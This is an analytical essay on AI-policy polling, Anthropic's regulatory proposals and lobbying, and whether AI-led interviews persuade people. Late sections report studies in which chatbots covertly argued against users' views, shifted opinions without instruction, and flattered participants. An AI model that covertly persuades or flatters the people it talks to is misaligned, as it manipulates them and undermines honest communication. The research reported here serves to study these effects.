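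*New Poll*, TechNet's press release for the November poll, overstated what voters had said. It announced that Americans overwhelmingly prefer Congress, not individual states, to lead on AI policy. But only 49% chose Congress, and the other choices were the president and "someone else", so nobody could pick the states by name. TechNet also announced that 68% of voters thought state and local authorities shouldn't set security standards for AI, but the question was about *national* security standards, which few people would expect a state to set.

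That same month, the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that, unlike TechNet, argues against preemption (a federal law that overrides state laws), got what looks like the opposite answer. In its *Poll*, carried out with YouGov, 57% of voters opposed a provision in a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence", and 19% supported it. Excluding those who weren't sure, 75% were opposed, the same share that TechNet found in favour of a single national policy.

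Both results can be true. If they describe the same voters, at least 32% must have wanted a national policy and also opposed the provision, because 75% and 57% add up to 132%. A voter might want national rules but not want Congress to cancel her state's rules before writing any of its own. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* reported that 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, an answer that TechNet's question did not offer.

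The institute's wording wasn't neutral either, since "block" sounds negative and some people dislike unrelated additions to spending bills. Mentioning the spending bill probably made little difference. In June, the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reported that 55% opposed a ten-year block on state rules when the question didn't mention a spending bill.

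The choice of options seems to have affected the results of these polls more than the accompanying arguments did. TechNet's intervening questions changed support by only four points in November and five in June. In a University of Maryland survey (2025), Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals in Congress to regulate AI.

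Support for a proposal can also depend on whose name is attached to it. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) describes an experiment about a plan to make AI firms transfer half their stock to a public fund. The polling company told a random subset of respondents that the plan came from Senator Bernie Sanders. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it. Among Republicans, it was 59% without his name and 48% with it. This suggests why an unpopular industry might prefer to present a proposal as the public's idea.

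### What Americans told Anthropic about governing AI

In the Public Record, 71% of Americans said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI. The figure was 79% for Democrats, 69% for independents and 68% for Republicans, and it ranged from 63% in Hawaii to 81% in the District of Columbia. The question combined development and regulation, so someone who wanted the government to help build AI and someone who wanted it to restrain the companies could both say yes.

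Respondents were less enthusiastic about government involvement in particular areas. Anthropic asked how heavily the government should be involved in eight areas, and a majority wanted more than a minimal role in only two, privacy (56%) and child safety (52%), with liability for harm close behind at 49%. A company that wanted light regulation could fairly quote these results alongside the 71%.

Anthropic also asked what should happen to make sure the industry develops AI in humanity's interest. People could choose three measures:

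- 47% chose holding AI companies legally liable for harm
- 44% chose putting safety before growth
- 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power
- 27% chose slowing AI development for safety

Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. State and local government got 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%. Most Americans want the government involved even though few trust it to make the decisions, perhaps because they prefer a regulator they distrust to none. Verasight also asked in June 2026 whether people had more trust in the US government or Anthropic to judge the safety of AI models, and 30% chose the government while 14% chose Anthropic.

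### Comparing the answers with Anthropic's proposals

In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes rules for companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would also have to publish the results, report serious incidents within 15 days and have an independent evaluator review their risk assessments. Anthropic also wants governments to be able to block or deter dangerous models.

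A companion document on the economy, also by Anthropic (2026), links policies for workers to the unemployment rate. Neither document cites the Public Record, but readers can set the survey's results beside what Anthropic proposes:

| Result in the Public Record | Closest proposal by Anthropic | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 71% want government involved | A government agency to oversee the largest developers | Close |
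| 56% want more than a minimal government role in privacy, and 52% in child safety | No new rules in the frameworks, but states may make their own | Weak |
| 47% chose legal liability | No new liability, but people keep existing rights to sue | Partial |
| 44% chose safety over growth | Mandatory safety tests and a way to block dangerous models | Fairly close |
| 29% chose watchdogs with real power | Independent evaluators who can publish criticism | Fairly close |
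| 27% chose slowing AI development | Blocking particular models, with no general slowdown | Weak |
| 15% trust AI companies to decide | Outside checks on the companies' own assessments | Close |
| 64% worry about job loss | Support for workers that grows as unemployment rises | Close |

The studies and the companies' positions match most closely on trust. Anthropic writes that "self-assessment is not enough" and proposes letting outside evaluators see unredacted risk reports and publish their disagreements. These evaluators might not count as watchdogs with real power, because they couldn't stop a release themselves and the developer would normally hire them. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may shop for the most generous evaluator, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

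The power to block models also depends on choices Anthropic leaves to lawmakers. One optional safeguard would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, not on its own assessment. If lawmakers adopted it, the government might be unable to stop a model that its own experts considered dangerous but the developer and the evaluator both thought safe.

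Anthropic's proposal would give people no new right to sue AI companies. If a chatbot's bad advice about medication puts a man in hospital and his state already lets him sue, he would keep that right, and the company couldn't claim immunity merely because it obeyed the federal rules. This would protect him against a weak federal law that shields AI companies. But the proposed fines would mainly punish companies for failures such as skipping a required test, and he wouldn't receive the money.

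Privacy and child safety are the areas where most people want government to act, but neither is among the four catastrophic risks. Anthropic says in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposals, that federal law should leave states free to regulate child safety and consumer protection. On its policy page, it also calls for child safety benchmarks that would apply to every provider. So the company supports action in these areas, but its proposals for them are much less detailed than those on biological weapons.

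The 27% understates the gap on pace. In independent polls, about two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast. Someone who agrees might still have chosen three other measures from Anthropic's list, so the 27% isn't the share who favour slowing down.

Anthropic does accept the case for slowing down when it comes to jobs. At around 10% unemployment, it would support regulations that manage how fast companies replace workers, as long as they applied to every company, because "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market". That is a good reason for a company not to slow down alone, but it is also a reason to ask the government to slow every company at once. The same reasoning would apply to slowing down for safety.

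In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay with the same title as the summary, the company's chief executive, Amodei, explains why he doesn't go further. He likens today's models to aeroplanes, which regulators test and can ground. He accepts that future systems may be more like nuclear materials and need stricter measures, but thinks governments should design policies for the dangers emerging now. Someone who expects the later dangers to arrive suddenly would find this too slow.

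Anthropic reported figures for only four of the measures and didn't print the full list, so readers can't tell whether it included a ban. The company wrote that the heaviest AI users were less inclined to say that development should be "slowed or stopped", which suggests that at least one question mentioned stopping. Anthropic published no separate figure for that answer. Pollsters can also leave an option out of public debate by asking about it and not reporting the result.

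### Polls and political money

Anthropic's clearest use of a poll in its political work came in February 2026, when it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. It cited polling in which 69% of Americans said the government was "not doing enough to regulate the use of AI", and added, "We agree" (Anthropic, 2026). The 69% figure isn't in the Public Record's published results. Anthropic had finished collecting answers for its own survey two months before the donation but hadn't yet published them.

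Anthropic published the Public Record results in June, and in July Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million. This time it could have cited its own survey, in which a large majority favored government involvement, but it argued instead from the growing power of AI models and its Advanced AI Framework. If Anthropic had commissioned the Public Record mainly to support its lobbying, the July announcement would have been an obvious place to use it.

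Anthropic says Public First Action may not use either donation to influence the election of any candidate. But the group has close links to super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reports two, one for each party, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports three by July. One of the three raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million.

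Anthropic has also presented its interviews as useful to government. On its policy page, it cites the 81,000 interviews and its research on personal guidance, and promises to keep publishing so that policymakers stay informed. This is a fairly modest claim, and the company doesn't use it to ask for less supervision. Anthropic doesn't appear to have cited the Public Record in testimony to Congress, though its staff could quote it in private meetings.

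Other companies and their allies want different rules. Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, says OpenAI's priorities in a memo discussed at the White House in March 2025 included preempting state AI laws. It also reports that OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on federal lobbying that year, up from just under $1.8 million. OpenAI's surveys would be of little help in arguing for preemption, because they asked people how a chatbot should behave or how scientists use AI and didn't ask whether Congress should override the states.

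The super PAC Leading the Future wants a national AI framework too. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) says the PAC has close ties with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that it and an affiliated non-profit promote AI's economic benefits to voters. OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that people's involvement with the group has been personal, that the company doesn't direct the group's activities and that no outside political group speaks for it.

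Opponents of the companies use polls in the same way. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, accuses AI companies of using heavy lobbying and "phony" coalitions to win people over, and responds with its own polling memo on public distrust of AI. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey report for the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone (2026) write that Republican leaders twice tried to "jam" preemption into bills Congress had to pass. The wording of these groups' questions warrants as much scrutiny as the wording of TechNet's.

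### Could strict rules suit Anthropic?

The MisAnthropic Statement doesn't base its charge of self-serving lobbying on the surveys, but a critic could make a good case for it from the proposals and the survey results together.

Anthropic already does much of what it wants the law to require. It publishes safety reports on its models and submits them to government testers in the United States and Britain before release. A law that made rivals do the same would cost Anthropic less than it cost them. The framework also asks for channels for developers to report distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. Such reporting may help security, but it would also protect Anthropic from imitators. The two popular measures missing from its proposals, new liability and a general slowdown, could both cost it a great deal.

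Compliance can also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If tests, reports and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a company with $500 million would spend 4%. Investors might then hesitate to fund a new competitor.

Anthropic denies wanting this, and wrote in February that the policies were not "for the benefit of Anthropic as an AI developer" and would bring companies like it more scrutiny. The framework's thresholds exempt most start-ups, and its fines would grow with a company's worldwide revenue. The objection is therefore weak as a defence of small start-ups, but stronger for a challenger that has just become large enough to fall under the rules.

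Supporters of state laws aren't the only people who face this kind of charge. In June 2025, TechNet's *New Poll* reported that 69% of voters believed a patchwork of state laws would "entrench big AI developers", but Morning Consult had asked them whether keeping up with 50 changing sets of laws would make it harder for smaller companies to develop AI. Both sides of the dispute over preemption say they are protecting small companies, so the claim alone is little evidence of anyone's motives.

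Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company seeking light rules would be unlikely to publish the finding that only 15% of Americans trust companies like it. Such a company might instead publish polls like TechNet's, which contain no questions about trust in AI companies, liability, or whether the government should be able to stop a dangerous model.

This reply counters the charge that Anthropic wants weak regulation, but not the charge that it wants strict rules that suit it. A company asking for independent evaluators benefits from a poll in which people distrust companies and trust experts. The findings on liability and slowing down are better evidence of candour, because they show support for measures Anthropic hasn't proposed. Anthropic listed liability among the main findings at the top of its article, but mentioned slowing down only further on.

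Verasight's poll, like Anthropic's survey, found public support for Anthropic's main proposals. Of its respondents, 89% wanted independent reviews of the most powerful models and 81% wanted the government to be able to block a risky release. They may have agreed without considering the drawbacks, since about two-thirds also supported making AI companies hand over half their stock. Anthropic has proposed a milder measure, investment accounts for Americans that could hold shares in AI companies.

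People can support a company's proposal without trusting its motives. Verasight found that 9% of Americans thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43% thought the companies had designed them mainly to benefit themselves. A company could have both aims. Amodei has argued for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and someone who believes that would want binding rules even if they also hurt competitors.

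The timing suggests that the survey didn't determine Anthropic's policies. The company already supported state transparency laws in 2025, before most of the answers came in. Amodei attributes its later move to stricter proposals to new evidence of danger, especially Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws. He also says that a "remarkable public backlash" has made politicians more open to action, so public opinion seems to have affected his view of what was possible more than of what was right. If a future version of the framework includes new liability for harm, Anthropic will have a better claim that it acted on what Americans told it.

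## Can interviews about AI persuade the people who take part or read them?

A company that asks people what they think of AI may also change their views. The interview could influence the person answering, the published results could influence readers, and a campaign about listening to the public could improve the company's reputation among people who never took part. No one seems to have published a test of any of these effects for Anthropic's studies.

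Critics have rarely accused the interviews of persuading people. Their objections to the sample, the scoring and the method don't depend on Claude changing anyone's mind. The Hard Questions film has drawn the accusation more directly. Fast Company Middle East quotes an Instagram commenter who said it "attempts to shift to optimism in the second half and dupe people". The interviews might also persuade people, and somebody ought to test whether they do.

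Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A company that used an interview to win people over while claiming only to want their opinions would be closer to manipulation. Questions can also change people unintentionally.

### How a question can change behaviour

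*Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior* (Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein, 1993), the best-known study of this effect, used a sample of more than 40,000 people, some of whom had answered a question about whether they planned to buy a car. Over the next six months, those who had answered the question bought cars at a rate more than 35% higher than those who hadn't. If 24 in every 1,000 would have bought a car anyway, the question raised that to about 32.

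One explanation is that the question brings an existing attitude to mind, which then influences the person's behaviour more. Asking people about behaviour they disapprove of can make them less likely to do it. The effect seems to strengthen attitudes people already have, so it would be a poor way to persuade sceptics.

Later research suggests that the effect is usually small. In 2016, Chantelle Wood and colleagues pooled 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people who do something from 50% to about 60%. In 2015, Angela Rodrigues and colleagues pooled only randomised trials on health behaviour and found an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, enough to raise that share from 50% to about 54%.

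*The effect of measuring intent on brand-level purchase behavior* (Fitzsimons and Morwitz, 1996) found that car owners were more likely to buy their current brand again if someone had asked about their buying plans. This is the finding most relevant to Anthropic, because everyone in the 81,000-person study already used Claude. The interview might have led some of them to use it more, even if their opinion of AI stayed the same. The comparison is loose because Claude asked people what they wished for, not what they planned to buy.

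Anthropic couldn't properly test whether its December 2025 interviews persuaded the people who took part, because it invited everyone with an eligible account, and those who accepted were probably keener than those who didn't. But it planned to offer its later wellbeing interviews to only a small subset of users. If it chose them at random, it could compare subsequent Claude use among everyone it invited, including those who declined, with use among everyone it didn't invite.

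An interview might also change people's attitudes by getting them to make the case for AI themselves. In a 1954 experiment by Irving Janis and Bert King, students who improvised a talk in favour of a position generally moved further towards it than students who listened to the same talk. Anthropic's participants did something similar when they described a good future with AI. But Claude also asked them what could go wrong, so they may have become both more hopeful and more worried.

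### Push polls and deliberative polls

A push poll is campaigning disguised as a survey. Callers might ask thousands of voters, "Would you still support Smith if you knew she wanted to close the hospital?", and hang up without recording the answers. The aim is to spread the claim, which may be false. Pollsters' professional bodies condemn push polls but accept message testing, in which a campaign tries out arguments on a normal-sized sample to learn which ones work. TechNet's polls, which repeated a question after a series of mostly one-sided arguments, look more like message testing than push polling.

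Anthropic's interviews don't fit the description of a push poll, because the company analysed the answers and published complaints about its own product.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes political campaigns using chatbots that text with voters, record what they care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. A chatbot can hold thousands of these conversations in a day. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who describes himself as "personally pretty against AI", said he adopted the technology to help voters feel "seen and listened to". Voters who get such a text may find it hard to tell whether the campaign is trying to learn their views or win their vote.

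Deliberative polls openly change people's opinions. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, developed the method. A random sample of people answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then answer the questionnaire again. Electricity companies in Texas held eight of these polls in the 1990s. On average, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from about 52% to 84%.

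A change of mind after a conversation isn't suspicious in itself, because a fair briefing can also change people's minds. It depends on what the participants heard. In an AI interview they hear only from a chatbot, and in Anthropic's case the company that made the chatbot has a stake in the subject. Meta has already paid for a study that measured people's opinions about AI before and after they discussed it, in a forum with Stanford that used Fishkin's method.

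### What chatbots can do when they argue

Chatbots can be very persuasive when told to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the subjects in advance and could win cash bonuses. The debaters moved ratings 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI moved them about 13 or 14 points more.

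Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

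Neither the 21-point nor the 1-point figure applies directly to an interviewer whose job is to ask questions, though a critic of Anthropic might cite the first and a defender the second. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI in their experiment to persuade with information, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. An interviewer makes few claims, so it lacks what seems to have been the main source of the persuasion.

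The result for hidden persuasion offers limited reassurance about interviews on AI. People may seldom discuss an economic policy with a chatbot, which would leave it few chances to argue, whereas an interview about AI stays on the subject throughout. It also gets people's attention for 10 or 15 minutes. Conversations with the persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were about as long, with a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers note that it's hard to get people to talk for that long outside a paid survey. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that persuasive power in experiments hasn't turned into persuasion in the real world. Lack of attention might be part of the reason, and a company that can get tens of thousands of people to do an interview has partly solved that problem.

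*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether an interviewer can persuade people. The researchers asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Some then talked aloud for about ten minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not instructed to take a side. Others only recorded a short statement of their views. Compared with those who made a recording, people who talked to the model moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Those who initially disagreed with that position moved more.

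So a chatbot can change opinions without being told to, apparently because of leanings it acquired in training. But GPT-4o went beyond interviewing. It introduced new facts or examples in 73% of these conversations and reframed what people said in nearly all of them. In the published transcripts, Claude also reframes people's answers, but it seems to offer far fewer facts. The people who made a recording hardly changed their ratings, which suggests that putting an opinion into words has little effect by itself. People may also feel pressure to give the approved answer about feminism, so the result may not carry over to AI.

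Frantzi and colleagues also coded the conversations for flattery and excessive agreement. People who received either enjoyed the conversation more and felt that the model shared their views, but they didn't change their opinions more than other participants did. If Claude's praise works the same way, an interview might improve people's feelings about Claude without making them more optimistic about AI.

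Participants may also resist an AI less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a human. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded, because they thought an AI's position was fixed and saw little point in trying to change it. In the same way, a participant might leave Claude's inaccurate paraphrase of their answer uncorrected and later half accept it.

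Warning people beforehand may help them resist persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief lesson gave people some protection. People who expect an argument can prepare for it, but Anthropic's participants expected to give their opinions.

### How published results might influence readers

People sometimes move towards what they believe most others think, which is known as the bandwagon effect. In a 2014 experiment, David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra gave Americans different figures for public support of the same policies, and higher figures raised people's own support. One possible reason is that readers assume so many people must have good grounds for their view.

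If Anthropic's results create a bandwagon effect, they could change readers' opinions in different ways. A reader who learns that 67% of interviewees view AI positively may become more hopeful. One who learns that 64% of Americans worry about AI and jobs may worry more, and learning that 71% want government involvement could make regulation more popular. When Anthropic presented the Public Record, it stressed the "broad consensus" among Americans, who it said were eager for AI's benefits, afraid of disruption and keen to hold the companies accountable. A bandwagon effect depends on consensus, and this one would favour Anthropic's policy proposals more than enthusiasm for AI.

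Individual stories may influence readers more than percentages do. In experiments published in 1994, Hans-Bernd Brosius and Anke Bathelt found that people judging how common an opinion was relied more on the cases quoted in a report than on its figures. Anthropic's Quote Wall consists entirely of such cases. Readers may overestimate how often AI changes lives if they remember the mute man's text-to-speech program, or the harm it does if they remember the lost friendship. Anthropic could test this by randomly assigning readers to see the article with quotations, without them, or not at all, then asking them all how most Claude users feel about AI.

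### Does it help to be seen listening?

On the Hard Questions website, Anthropic says it does its work "in the open by listening to the hard questions people have". This could improve its reputation even if the film changes no one's mind about AI. In a 2025 field experiment by Erik Santoro, David Broockman and colleagues, participants talked by video about unauthorised immigrants with someone trained to persuade them. Attentive listening made participants think better of the persuader but did not make the message more persuasive.

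The film's reviewers noticed both kinds of appeal. Creative Moment's *Anthropic asks the hard questions, but has it built your trust?* says that the film's shift in tone guides viewers towards AI's good side. The reviewer also points out that humility has long sold products, citing Volkswagen's "Think Small" advertisements, which presented the Beetle's size as a strength when Americans admired big cars.

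It is unknown whether the film persuaded viewers. Anthropic gave no figure for the film's effect when it launched the campaign. The mixed YouTube comments that TechRadar collected can't answer this, because they don't show what the commenters thought of Anthropic beforehand. Amodei attributes the public's negative view of AI to a decades-old distrust of companies and governments, which one film would be unlikely to reverse.

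A company that wanted to persuade the public could reach far more people with a film than with interviews. Suppose the interviews made each of the 80,508 participants 2 points more favourable to AI on a 100-point scale. A film with 20 million viewers would produce the same total change if it moved each viewer by less than a hundredth of a point. The participants also already used Claude, so they were unlikely to be the people who most needed persuading.

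### A test with random assignment

Anthropic's published results on the 81,000 interviews don't include measurements of people's attitudes before and after they were interviewed. Its wellbeing study questioned people twice but had no comparison group that skipped the first round, so it can't show how taking part affected them.

A better test would randomly assign people to an interview with Claude, a plain questionnaire on the same subjects, or nothing. They would rate AI and Anthropic from 0 to 100 a week or two beforehand, just after the interview or questionnaire, and a month later. Giving the first ratings might itself affect people, so a random half of each group should skip them. The other half should answer them among unrelated questions, as Frantzi and colleagues' participants did with questions on social media and climate change.

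The required sample is fairly modest:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² × (1 − r²) / shift²

Here SD is the standard deviation of the ratings, r is the correlation between a person's ratings before and after, and the two constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real shift at the usual 5% threshold. If SD is 25 and r is 0.8, detecting a shift of 2 points takes about 880 people per group. The shift that Frantzi and colleagues found would be 3.7 points on this scale. If a quarter of people drop out within the month, each group needs to start with nearly 1,200. The half who skip the first ratings give less precise estimates, so a cautious researcher might double that number.

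| Result, compared with the group that did nothing | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The interview and the questionnaire change attitudes equally | Thinking about the subject changes people's views |
| Only the interview changes attitudes to AI | Claude's follow-ups or paraphrases have an influence |
| The interview raises ratings of Anthropic but not of AI | People like a company that listens to them |
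| A change just after the interview disappears within a month | The interview had a passing effect on mood or politeness |

The analysis should include people who abandon the interview, because dropping them would leave mostly those who enjoyed it. The follow-up after a month matters because persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

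The researchers should also record, with people's consent, how much they use Claude afterwards, because a short conversation can change behaviour without changing beliefs much. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) randomly assigned about 4,000 Americans to groups, some of which talked to an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. The conversation barely changed how people understood inflation, but it changed how their expectations affected their spending.

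An outside group would be best placed to run the test, and it should recruit both users and non-users of Claude. Existing users may already like the product too much for their ratings to rise, and their later use could show whether the interview kept customers but not whether it could win new ones.
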